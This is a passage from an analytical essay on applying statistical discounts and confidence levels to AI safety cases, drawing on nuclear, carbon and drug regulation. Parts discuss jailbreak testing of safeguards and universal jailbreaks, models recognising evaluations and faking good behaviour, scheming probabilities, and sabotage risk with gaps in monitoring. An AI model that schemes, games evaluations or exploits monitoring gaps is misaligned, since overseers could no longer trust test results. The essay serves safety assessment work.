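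The reviewers also compared what the tests measured with what DeepMind wanted to conclude. The results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model didn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the stronger claim that it lacked such stealth in real deployment. The reviewers reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. They declined to publish probabilities because these would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the tests matched deployment.

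Both lines of argument also depend on the premise that severe harm requires stealth. The reviewers' counterexample is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. If the premise is false, the model could fail every stealth test and still cause severe harm. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, so they may have held it to a higher standard than DeepMind intended.

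### How caution multiplies

Analysts usually estimate harm by multiplying several uncertain numbers, such as how many people attempt an attack and how much damage each attack does. They often describe each number with a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that could easily be several times higher or lower than the middle estimate.

Suppose three independent lognormal factors are equally uncertain, and let σ be the standard deviation of each one's logarithm. On the logarithmic scale, each factor's 95th percentile is 1.645σ above its median. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so setting all three at their 95th percentiles puts the product 3 × 1.645σ, or about 4.93σ, above its median.

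The product's standard deviation is √3 × σ, or 1.73σ, rather than 3σ, because independent errors partly cancel. The chosen value is therefore 4.93/1.73, or 2.85, standard deviations above the median, close to the 99.8th percentile. An analyst who wanted a 5 percent chance of being too low gets a 0.2 percent chance instead.

The table below assumes that the 95th percentile of each factor is double its median.

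| Independent factors | All set at the 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median | True 95th percentile of the product | Chance that the stacked value is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.3 | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.7 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.0 | 1 in 10 million |

This effect, called compounded conservatism, is weaker when the factors share causes. If the logarithms of each pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5, the product of three 95th-percentile values is at about the 98th percentile. If the three factors always rise and fall together, the product is exactly at the 95th percentile, so stacking adds no extra caution. Dependence therefore makes stacking more reasonable, although it weakens a case built on several lines of argument.

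The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser criticized this kind of stacking in a 1986 article, *The Perils of Prudence*, arguing that cautious risk assessments distort regulation by drawing attention to the hazards that people understand least. Suppose analysts expect one hazard to kill 10 people a year, with an upper estimate of 15, and another to kill 2, with an upper estimate of 50. A regulator that ranks hazards by their upper estimates will prioritize the second, although eliminating the first would save five times as many lives on average.

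Adam Finkel, a specialist in risk assessment, defended cautious estimates against this criticism. He argued that the assessments were less cautious than critics claimed, partly because analysts also left out factors that would have raised the estimated risk, such as some people's unusual sensitivity to a chemical.

The arithmetic partly supports this defence. If analysts are overconfident and each factor's σ is really twice what they think, the three stacked values only reach about the 92nd percentile of the product. Lognormal distributions also have long upper tails, which pull the mean above the median. If the 95th percentile of each factor is ten times its median, the mean of the three-factor product is about 19 times its median, so an analyst who used the product of the medians as a best estimate would understate the average harm about 19-fold. But neither argument shows that stacking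 adds the right amount of caution, because the extra caution depends on how many factors the analyst happened to multiply.

### What over-caution costs in nuclear safety

In the Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), British nuclear operators give examples of stacking in practice and warn that over-caution, as well as under-caution, "can be the enemy of safety". If analysts estimate a radiation dose by multiplying three inputs and make each ten times worse than its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate. If each of those inputs were the 95th percentile of an independent lognormal distribution with the best estimate as its median, the 95th percentile of the dose would be only 54 times its median.

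At one site, analysts overestimated the radiation from nuclear fuel on a ramp, so the operator installed a system to lock the door whenever fuel was there. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened. The system was working, but the radiation was too weak to trigger it or to be a safety concern.

In another example, specialists said they couldn't prove that packages of self-heating radioactive material would never leak if the ventilation failed, so safety analysts assumed that they would. Several weeks later, the analysts concluded that the store needed another fan with its own electricity supply and a backup generator, strict operating instructions and a yearly emergency exercise. The specialists then did a fuller analysis that included heat loss by conduction, and found that no leak could reasonably occur.

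Unnecessary precautions can also add risk. Extra safety equipment at a nuclear plant needs maintenance, and the radiation doses to maintenance workers may outweigh the benefit. A complicated safety case can delay the dismantling of an old plant, which leaves the hazard in place for longer. An AI developer could similarly spend its testing time on a danger that looks large only because several cautious assumptions were multiplied together, and neglect a more likely one.

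The Safety Case Forum wants the overall result to be cautious but doesn't require every input to be. For calculations that multiply many inputs, the Forum suggests setting two of them at about the 95th percentile and the rest at their means. With ten of the factors in the table above, this gives a result at the 94th percentile of the product, very close to the target. With only three factors, the result is at the 98th percentile.

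Some of the advice could make results too favourable. The forum recommends an intensive search for excess caution when a calculated dose is slightly above a threshold, but sees no need for one when a well-supported result is slightly below it. If analysts look for excess caution only in results that fail, they will turn some correct failures into passes. The forum also warns that teams may cite the same spare margin for one new problem after another until none is left. Its members pay for over-cautious safety cases, and it mentions fewer examples of too little caution than of too much. In one example of too little, an author assumed a fire rate of one in 10,000 years for a facility despite knowing of two fires there in ten years.

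### Applying caution once

Analysts can avoid stacking cautious assumptions by running a Monte Carlo simulation with a full distribution for each input and choosing a cautious value, such as the 95th percentile, only for the final result. ART's carbon standard does this by applying one deduction after the simulation.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the harm from AI-assisted cybercrime by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. If these four factors were independent and lognormal, each with a 95th percentile double its median, multiplying their 95th percentiles would give 16 times the median harm, while the 95th percentile of the simulated harm would be 4 times the median.

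Data on harm from AI is scarce, so experts estimate the inputs. For each input, they give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. They then discuss and revise their answers. A risk model can have dozens of inputs, most of which the experts estimate for about five levels of AI ability. One model can take up to a month of their part-time work. To save time, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups.

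The simulation also has to represent how the inputs are related. An expert who is pessimistic about one input may be pessimistic about the others too, so Murray and colleagues take all the values in each draw from the same expert. Mixing experts within a draw would cancel out some of their disagreement and make the final range too narrow.

Murray and colleagues believe that carrying ranges through the calculation makes high confidence in a top-level claim possible, which Barrett and colleagues had found very hard to reach. That is true only if the ranges reflect the real uncertainty and the model is complete. For simplicity, their model assigns zero probability to unlisted routes to a successful attack. This omission makes the estimated harm too low, and more simulation runs can't correct it.

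Evaluators of AI models could supply a distribution for sampling error, but they have little basis for choosing one for evaluation awareness. If they leave evaluation awareness out, the simulated range will look misleadingly precise. If they guess a distribution, most of the final allowance may come from that guess. Reviewers can at least see how much the guess contributes if the developer publishes the result with and without it.

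A regulator that has to set a discount for each test result can still limit stacking by making the individual discounts smaller. For three equally uncertain, independent lognormal factors, setting each at its 83rd percentile puts the product at its 95th. For ten such factors, the 70th percentile is enough. The 70 percent bounds in process safety therefore seem less lax when engineers multiply many independent inputs. This reasoning doesn't apply to a carbon programme that uses the bound once, on the final reduction, or to an AI case in which a single source of error dominates.

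### The dispute over numerical confidence

Simulated percentiles describe uncertainty about a quantity, such as the annual damage from cybercrime. Confidence in an argument is harder to calculate. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examined twelve methods of calculating it. For nine of them, Graydon and Holloway could construct cases that gave implausible results. Only two of the twelve had been assessed empirically, and the usual support for a method was one example in which its answer looked sensible.

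In one test, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 to 0.01 percent, but calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent. In another, a method that averages confidence across claims gave 72.5 percent for one claim at 95 percent and another at 50 percent. Splitting the stronger claim into ten claims, each still at 95 percent, raised the average to 90.9 percent without any new evidence.

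Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these failures come from using a calculation to judge whether an argument is sound. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers would have rejected the case with the incomplete hazard list before calculating anything. If they had continued, the new method would have multiplied by 0.01 percent and given almost no confidence in the system. Bloomfield and Rushby call the split-claim example contrived. Ten small test campaigns should each justify less confidence than one large campaign, so the average shouldn't jump.

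This deals with the extreme cases, but reviewers still have to decide when a claim is too weak to count as true and whether a developer has split a claim to raise the average. The rule may also exclude most AI cases for now. The 2026 review of DeepMind's case didn't estimate overall confidence because the reviewers had found gaps in the logic and defeaters that DeepMind had not resolved.

Engineers also worry about how long it takes to put numbers on an argument. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence takes 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. They assume five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how claims combine. A disputed AI evaluation may take more than an hour to judge, but even at an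 hour each, the roughly 132 pieces of evidence in an argument of this size would alone take about 132 hours.

Graydon and Holloway want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relies on these numbers to approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a better-reasoned method, but not that kind of test. AI developers could collect the data by recording their confidence in each claim before release and checking later which claims were false. If more than about 5 in 100 claims rated at 95 percent turned out to be false, reviewers would know the ratings were too high, and by roughly how much. This would work for claims about test scores or safeguards, which turn out to be false often enough for reviewers to count the errors, but not for the claim that a model won't cause a catastrophe.

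## Applying an explicit discount to an AI safety case

Claims about safeguards are a sensible place to try out a discount because they turn out false often enough for people to learn from the errors. In this example, a hypothetical developer's safety case claims that its safeguards let through fewer than 1 percent of misuse attempts. Testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get forbidden help from the model, and 2 succeed. All the numbers are illustrative, including the size of the discount.

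### Two successes in 1,000 attempts

The best estimate of the failure rate is 0.2 percent, a fifth of the limit. To allow for sampling luck, the evaluators look for the failure rate p at which testers would get two or fewer successes only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^1000 + 1,000p(1 − p)^999 + 499,500p²(1 − p)^998 = 0.05

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two successes. The solution is about 0.63 percent, which is still under the limit.

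But the testers had limited time and skill, and a determined attacker might do better. Suppose a published rule doubles the bound to allow for this elicitation gap. The discounted failure rate is then 1.26 percent, and the claim fails. Because the rule doubles the bound instead of the best estimate, it also affects a developer with a perfect score, whose bound rises from 0.30 percent to 0.60 percent.

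If the rule uses a 70 percent bound with the same safeguards and test results, the figure is 0.36 percent before doubling and 0.72 percent after, so the claim passes.

| Successes in 1,000 | Best estimate | 95% bound, doubled | 70% bound, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.95%, pass | 0.49%, pass |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.26%, fail | 0.72%, pass |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.55%, fail | 0.95%, pass |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.83%, fail | 1.18%, fail |

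The claim passes with at most one successful attack under the 95 percent rule and at most three under the 70 percent rule. The elicitation factor matters just as much. With two successes, the claim would pass under the 95 percent rule if the factor were below about 1.6 and would fail under the 70 percent rule if it were above about 2.8.

There is no particular evidence for a factor of two. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about one test set-up unless it describes the elicitation. The same applies to a discount, so a rule would have to state the testing effort to which the factor of two applies, such as 40 hours per tester with automated attack tools, and set a higher factor for weaker testing.

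### Adding a 5 percent doubt about the test

Suppose reviewers think there is a 5 percent chance that the test doesn't reflect real use at all, for example because attackers have a method that none of the testers tried. In that case, the safeguards might stop nothing. Under the x + y − xy bound from reliability engineering, the overall failure rate could be as high as 6.2 percent with the doubled 95 percent bound, or 5.7 percent with the doubled 70 percent bound.

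The claim now fails by a wide margin under either rule, so the argument over confidence levels no longer matters. More testing of the same kind can't bring the figure below 5 percent. To get below 1 percent with the 70 percent bound, reviewers would have to reduce their doubt from 5 percent to less than 0.3 percent.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on estimating the risk of rare catastrophes, shows how far such doubt can outweigh the original estimate. A report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is unsound, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

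No single percentage discount can account for this kind of doubt, because the multiplier needed depends on the best estimate. Going from 0.2 to 6.2 percent means multiplying the best estimate by 31, but a developer with a best estimate of 0.02 percent would have to multiply it by over 250 to reach the same 5 percent floor. A rule could instead add five percentage points to every result, but then no developer could support a claim below 5 percent. For the 1 percent claim, this would amount to rejecting the test.

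A discount therefore suits measurable errors, such as sampling error and, with some effort, the gains from better elicitation, but doubt about whether the test reflects real use needs a different approach.

One option is to find different evidence for a weaker limit that would hold even if the test were misleading. Strigini (2025) calls this a "backup" claim in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*. Strigini notes that safety analyses often contain the material for one, although it would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

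Suppose the AI developer has records of real attacks on an earlier model with similar safeguards, and they show that the failure rate would be at most 5 percent even if the new test were worthless. The overall figure with the doubled 70 percent bound is then:

0.95 × 0.72% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.93%

The claim passes again. It would still fail with the doubled 95 percent bound, because 0.95 × 1.26 percent is already too high. The records help because they don't depend on the test. Another thousand prompts from the same testers wouldn't provide a backup claim.

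Reviewers could also limit what the developer may claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for papers at a leading AI conference when outsiders can't check the evidence, even in confidence. Authors could still report such a result as context, but couldn't use it to conclude that a model is below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. The proposal addresses secret evidence, but the same approach works when the validity of a test is in doubt. The invented developer could claim that testers with stated skills and budgets succeed in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, which its test supports with 95 percent confidence. It would need other evidence to make claims about real attackers.

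The strictest response is to refuse to count the result as evidence of safety. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. Under their proposal, a developer that can't justify its assumptions could still use the tests to look for danger, but not to argue that a model is safe, and regulators could halt development. They think developers may be able to justify the assumptions for misuse by people, but see no current way to do so for harm that an AI system causes on its own. Refusal might therefore be too harsh for the invented misuse case, but reasonable if the developer were using a similar test to show that its model would never sabotage its work.

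### Where a discount enters the example safeguards case

The published example safety case by Clymer and colleagues measures how much time people need to get past the safeguards, rather than a simple pass rate, and then estimates how many would give up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped to write it, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the aim is to connect test results to thresholds, so that developers can make transparent decisions about releasing a model.

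The example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend over two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the evaluators record how many hours each tester spends evading the safeguards. The developer combines these records into a curve, E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. It then estimates annual risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

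Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. If a novice makes Q requests a day, the safeguards enter through this equation:

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

Novices make the same progress with safeguards as without, but later. Suppose a novice needs answers to 300 requests and can use 10 answers a day. This takes 30 days without safeguards, or 90 days if evading the safeguards adds 60.

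The developer should apply a discount for sampling error and weak elicitation to the evasion time, because that is what the test measured. Halving the evasion time from 60 days to 30 cuts the total time from 90 days to 60. The effect on risk depends on how many novices would persist for each of those totals. If 10 percent would continue for 90 days and 20 percent for 60, the discount roughly doubles the risk. If the shares are 1 and 10 percent, it multiplies the risk by ten. Adding a flat percentage to the final risk estimate would not account for this difference, so the developer should apply the discount before running the model.

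The invented test result can also be converted into time. If each attempt takes an hour and has the same chance of success, an attacker needs 500 hours on average to get one answer at a failure rate of 0.2 percent. At the discounted rate of 1.26 percent, it takes about 80 hours, or two working weeks. This conversion no longer holds if an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any request, because the first answer might take 80 hours and the next 299 almost no time.

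Clymer and colleagues get the other inputs mostly from experts, whom they ask to estimate conservatively. They also list six simplifying assumptions, such as a fixed number of attempts each year. They acknowledge that some of these are false but say that all can be made conservative. If experts raise their estimates of the number of attempts and the damage, and a regulator then discounts the evasion time, the caution compounds. The regulator would need to know how cautious the other inputs already are to set a sensible discount.

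The 5 percent doubt about validity belongs with two other claims in the argument: that the harmful requests resemble real ones, and that the model behaves in tests as it does in deployment. Shortening the evasion curve doesn't address this doubt, because the whole curve might be wrong. The example supports the second claim with reasoning instead of a measurement. Part of that reasoning is that, in May 2025, language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would now need stronger evidence, because newer models often recognise tests.

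Clymer and colleagues partly deal with such errors by continuing to test after release. The developer pays people to report jailbreaks, watches black markets for them, and commits to fixing a dangerous weakness or restricting access within a month. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working completely, but risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to make progress. A one-month response is fast enough in that case, but it would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few days. The developer also still has to find out that the jailbreak exists.

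### What a published discount could improve

A developer that narrowly fails would have a reason to test more. If the hypothetical developer ran 2,000 attempts and 4 succeeded, its best estimate would still be 0.2 percent, but the doubled 95 percent bound would drop to 0.91 percent and the claim would pass. A fixed factor of two doesn't reward better elicitation, though, because stronger testers would probably find more failures and the developer would still have to double the result. The rule could offer a factor of 1.5 to developers whose testers had shown, on deliberately weakened safeguards, that they could find most of the flaws. With the original two successes, the adjusted bound would then be 0.94 percent, low enough to pass.

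Clymer and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between effort and caution that doesn't involve a percentage. A developer can tell its testers the correct answers in advance, which is convenient but makes the attack easier than it would be for a novice. The developer can instead recruit testers who don't know the answers and penalise them for submitting wrong ones. This takes more work, but the result is more realistic and usually more favourable to the developer.

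A discount would also make caution easier to see and compare. A reader who sees 0.2, 0.63 and 1.26 percent side by side can tell how much of the final figure comes from sampling and how much from elicitation. Developers often don't publish enough to calculate even the sampling part. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

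Applying the same discount to different tests doesn't make their results comparable. One company might get 0.72 percent with professional hackers and another the same figure with students. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research showing that differences in reported attack success often come from how people measured it rather than how good the attacks were. A regulator would need to standardise much of the test before it could rank companies by their discounted scores.

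Fixing the rule in advance, as is done with the margin in a drug trial, would stop the developer from switching to 70 percent confidence after failing at 95, and Kaur recommends this kind of registration for AI evaluations. Developers could still argue afterwards about how answers were graded. In the example safeguards case, graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). If two answers in the invented test score 0.9 and two more score 0.6, there are two successes with a cut-off of 0.7 and four with a cut-off of 0.5. The claim passes under the 70 percent rule in the first case and fails in the second. The published discount rule therefore has to include the grading rules, or developers will argue about those instead.

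### What could go wrong

A figure like 1.26 percent looks more precise than it is, since half of it comes from a factor that somebody chose. Estimates further up the argument, where test scores are turned into risks, are even less precise. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot study, experts put the chance of a cyberattack succeeding with help from the AI models of the time at 30 to 35 percent. For a model that could solve every task in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, their estimates ranged from 40 to 65 percent. Uncertainty that large would far outweigh an adjustment of a few tenths of a percentage point to a test score.

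Leaving the numbers out doesn't remove the guess, however. A developer that reports 0.63 percent with no allowance for weak elicitation has in effect used a factor of one, which is harder to defend than two. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which links benchmark scores to nine models of cyber risk, argues more generally that publishing uncertain estimates in detail lets experts find exactly where they disagree. A reader who thinks the elicitation factor should be three can quickly recalculate the result, but not if the safety case only describes its estimate as "appropriately conservative". Rounding 1.26 percent to "a bit over 1 percent" would also avoid implying too much precision.

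A discount can penalise developers for disclosing their doubts. Suppose two companies get the same test results, but only one discloses a 5 percent doubt about their validity. Its figure rises to 5.7 percent and it fails, while the company that discloses no doubt passes at 0.72 percent. Carbon programmes have the same problem with countries that leave out sources of error. This matters because AI developers still disclose a lot voluntarily. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's August risk report with disclosing alarming information that the company didn't have to.

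Regulators could reduce the penalty by setting the discount themselves, with the same default for every company. The default also has to be worse than what most honest companies would measure. If the default elicitation factor is two and a company finds that better testers triple the failure rate, it gains by hiding the finding, whereas with a default of four it would gain by publishing. However, a high default would fail some safe models whose developers can't afford the extra testing.

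People may also pay most attention to the errors that are easiest to calculate. Reviewers could spend weeks debating 70 and 95 percent bounds while overlooking a systematic error many times larger. Anthropic (2026) described such a situation when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. No discount on the test scores would have resolved this, so Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

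A discount rule could at least require developers to list the errors it doesn't cover. Kaur proposes a reporting form with an entry where developers would have to admit that some harms may be too rare for any feasible test to rule out, and name the other evidence they are relying on. The list is easy to ignore if the discounted score decides the release, so reviewers would need the power to reject a passing score because of something on the list.

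The last difficulty is that sometimes nobody knows which direction of adjustment is cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether current chemical and biological evaluations overstate or understate the risk. For instance, these evaluations mostly test single tools, but a real project might combine several AI systems.

Delaying a new model can also be dangerous. Suppose long experience shows that the safeguards on the invented developer's current model fail 3 percent of the time. The new model's safeguards have a discounted failure rate of 1.26 percent, which exceeds the 1 percent limit, so the developer keeps using the old, less reliable ones. The delay would make sense only if the new model were so capable that each failure did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a failure of the current one. Clymer and colleagues warn that very conservative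 evaluations could end up "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

This is a good argument against applying a discount to one option in isolation. Reviewers can estimate the harm from releasing the new model and the harm from waiting, and allow for uncertainty in both. They may still lean against release, because people can usually reverse a delay more easily than a catastrophe. But that is a judgement about the consequences of each mistake, and they should state it openly instead of hiding it in the discount.

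### If strong safety cases are out of reach

All of this assumes that a developer would hold back a model that failed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will manage to make "high-assurance" safety cases for very powerful AI, or that they will stop if they can't. Such a case might have to show that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, is below 0.25 percent. If companies build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work within about four years, Greenblatt puts their chance of making such cases at less than 20 percent.

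One reason is security, since companies would probably have to protect their models from theft by the most capable governments. Another is scheming, because even if nearly all the evidence were reassuring, Greenblatt could imagine still putting the chance that a model was scheming at about 3 percent, and a developer would need further arguments to reduce the risk roughly thirteenfold. Greenblatt also expects companies to keep going because of competition, and thinks a more responsible company often shouldn't pause while less careful rivals continue.

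Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, reports some of the same difficulties from inside Anthropic. The company had hoped to make three largely independent arguments about one of its models: that it couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it wouldn't want to, and that staff would stop it if it tried. None was strong enough by itself, because the model could already do some real damage without monitoring, Anthropic couldn't rule out rare lapses in the model's behaviour, and the company's monitoring had gaps. Anthropic instead made a few dozen smaller claims and called the result a "risk report", because for many engineers "safety case" implies methods backed by decades of failure statistics.

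Greenblatt prefers risk analysis to safety cases when a company would probably go ahead anyway. A discount can still be useful in a risk report, because readers also need to know how far off a favourable test result might be. The invented developer could publish 0.2 and 1.26 percent together, along with its reviewers' doubt about validity, without setting a pass mark. Bowman found that writing a risk report also exposed weaknesses that the company could fix. One was a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the possible routes to catastrophe, and fixing it would probably do more for safety than any adjustment to a test score.

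## How discount rates and thresholds are chosen

The hypothetical developer's safeguards passed at 70 percent confidence and failed at 95 percent, but they would have passed at 95 percent with an elicitation factor of 1.5 instead of 2. The safeguards were the same in each case, so a critic could reasonably object that the outcome depends on numbers somebody picked, and that any discount rate would be arbitrary.

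Some numbers are arbitrary in the sense that nobody has a reason for them. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest that a danger threshold for models with published weights could be set halfway to the level of a human expert. They have good reasons to stay well below that level, because safeguards on such models are easy to remove and nobody can recall the weights, but they give no reason for choosing a half rather than a third. The FDA's tenfold factor for first doses is only slightly better supported, since it has a long history but no cited test comparing it with other factors. The remedy is to look for evidence and label the number a placeholder until some is found.

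Other numbers are conventions. Any value within a reasonable range would do, and it matters more that everyone uses the same one. Ronald Fisher, who popularised the 5 percent limit for statistical significance in the 1920s, called it convenient. Barnett and Wren (2019), in *Examination of CIs in health and medical journals from 1976 to 2019*, found that 99.7 percent of the published confidence intervals with a known level used 95 percent. The standard could easily have been different. According to Shafer (2026), in *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking*, the French mathematician Joseph Fourier set the limit of practical certainty at about 4.2 standard deviations. Chance alone produces an error that large about 1 time in 45,000, compared with 1 in 20 for Fisher's limit. A convention at least stops a developer from choosing a level such as 93 percent because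 its result passes there.

The choice of number can also rest on an unstated value judgement. Someone who prefers a 70 percent bound to a 95 percent one accepts a higher risk of passing an unsafe system in exchange for a lower risk of failing a safe one. More data can't settle whether that is a good trade, but it's possible to work out what trade the number implies.

### The costs behind a confidence level

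Suppose a regulator has to settle on one figure for a failure rate. If the figure is too low, each percentage point of error costs k. If it is too high, each point costs 1. Let F(q) be the probability that the true rate is no higher than the chosen figure, q. Raising q slightly saves k in the cases where the true rate is higher, and costs 1 in the cases where it isn't. The regulator should keep raising q until the two balance:

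k × (1 − F(q)) = F(q)

F(q) = k / (k + 1)

The best figure is therefore the k/(k + 1) quantile, which has that probability of being at or above the true rate. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the same rule for people deciding how much protection to buy against an uncertain event. If a metre of flood wall costs 1 and a metre of unprotected flooding costs 20, they should build to the 95th percentile of possible flood heights.

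The same fraction is the threshold for a pass-or-fail decision. If releasing an unsafe model is k times as bad as delaying a safe one, the regulator should allow the release only when the probability that the model is safe exceeds k/(k + 1).

The formula can also be reversed to find the k that a confidence level implies. A level of 70 percent gives 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, while 95 percent gives 19 and 97.5 percent gives 39. Strictly, a confidence bound doesn't give the probability that the true failure rate lies below it, but it can be close to a bound that does. After 300 harmful requests with no failures, an analyst who initially treated every failure rate as equally likely would put the 95th percentile at 0.99 percent, which matches the 95 percent confidence bound to two decimal places.

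For that test, the figure isn't very sensitive to k. It is 0.40 percent if k is 2.3, 0.99 percent if k is 19 and 1.22 percent if k is 39. Two regulators who disagree seventeenfold about the relative costs would report figures that differ threefold.

The next table applies the formula to conventions in carbon accounting, drug regulation and engineering. Two of the carbon rules come from Neeff's comparison of how much risk of over-crediting different schemes allow. Verra's Verified Carbon Standard, a set of rules for voluntary credits, allows a 5 percent risk, and the Kyoto Protocol's procedure for correcting faulty national inventories allows 25 percent.

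| Field | Rule | One-sided confidence | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | Green Climate Fund, at a half-width of 80% | About 53% | 1.1 |
| Carbon | FCPF, at a half-width of 80% | About 60% | 1.5 |
| Carbon | TREES 2.0 | 70% | 2.3 |
| Carbon | Kyoto Protocol inventory corrections | 75% | 3 |
| Carbon | Verified Carbon Standard | 95% | 19 |
| Drugs | Upper end of a two-sided 95% interval | 97.5% | 39 |
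| Drugs | Tenfold factor for first doses | Unknown | Unknown |
| Engineering | Failure rates under IEC 61511 | 70% | 2.3 |
| Engineering | Past-use clause in IEC 61508, read as one-sided or two-sided | 90% or 95% | 9 or 19 |
| Engineering | A-basis and B-basis strengths | 95% | 19 |

Read literally, the table implies that the FDA weighs an unsafe error about 17 times as heavily as refinery engineers do, which is hard to believe. The engineers can tolerate a 70 percent level because they multiply many such bounds in one calculation, which compounds the caution, and because a refinery has other layers of protection. The level has also become customary in that field. SINTEF's *PDS Data Handbook* (2010), a Norwegian source of failure data, has a section on "Upper 70% Values". If an AI regulator copied the 70 percent level but applied it only once, to a safeguard with no backup, it would have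 neither the compounded caution nor the other layers of protection.

### Where the cost formula fails

The formula assumes that every extra point of error adds the same harm. If an error twice as large does four times the harm, the best figure is a statistic called an expectile, as *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) explains in a study of call centres. An expectile depends on the size of the errors on each side as well as their likelihood. With k at 19 and 300 clean requests, it is 0.82 percent instead of 0.99 percent, because large errors on the cautious side also count for more.

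Catastrophic possibilities make the formula unstable. Suppose reviewers think there is a 5 percent chance that the 300-request test is worthless and the safeguards stop nothing. The best figure is 1.9 percent if k is 18 but 100 percent if k is 20, because the required quantile then falls in the 5 percent of cases where the test was worthless. Nobody knows the relative costs precisely enough to choose between 18 and 20. For the worst harms, such as human extinction, many people would also refuse to set any ratio between the harm and the cost of a delay.

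The formula also needs a probability distribution. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes tend to give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Evaluation awareness has the same problem, because nobody knows the 95th percentile of its effect. In these cases a published k would still show how much caution the regulator wants, but it couldn't be used to calculate a discount.

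This answers part of the objection. When the error has a known distribution and ordinary consequences, people can derive a discount rate from a value judgement that they can state and dispute. Otherwise, the discount is a guess, and labelling it "95 percent" would make it look calculated.

### What happens around a fixed line

Even a well-chosen discount rate or threshold can cause problems when a small difference in results has a large effect on the decision. Stepped carbon deductions can double when a country's uncertainty rises by two points, and one more successful attack can make a safety case fail if it crosses the threshold. Developers then have a strong reason to care about small differences near the threshold.

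Published medical results show this effect. Barnett and Wren extracted over 968,000 confidence intervals from the abstracts of medical papers and another 350,000 from full texts. The intervals were for ratios, such as the risk of death with a treatment divided by the risk without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and researchers call a result statistically significant if the 95 percent interval excludes 1. Barnett and Wren found an excess of intervals that only just excluded 1.

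Barnett and Wren compared these with over 100,000 intervals from a project that had analysed every pairing of 17 depression treatments across 22 outcomes, whether or not the results were interesting. Those intervals showed no glut. In the published abstracts, the pattern had not improved in recent years. It comes from some mix of journals preferring significant results and researchers reanalysing their data until they get one (p-hacking). Barnett and Wren didn't estimate the size of the bias or separate the two causes.

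*Publication Bias in Psychology* found that results in that field that just reached significance outnumbered those that just missed it by about 3 to 1. Evidence of this kind needs some care, because *Reanalyzing Head et al. (2015)* found that one well-known demonstration of widespread p-hacking did not hold up under several other reasonable analyses of the data.

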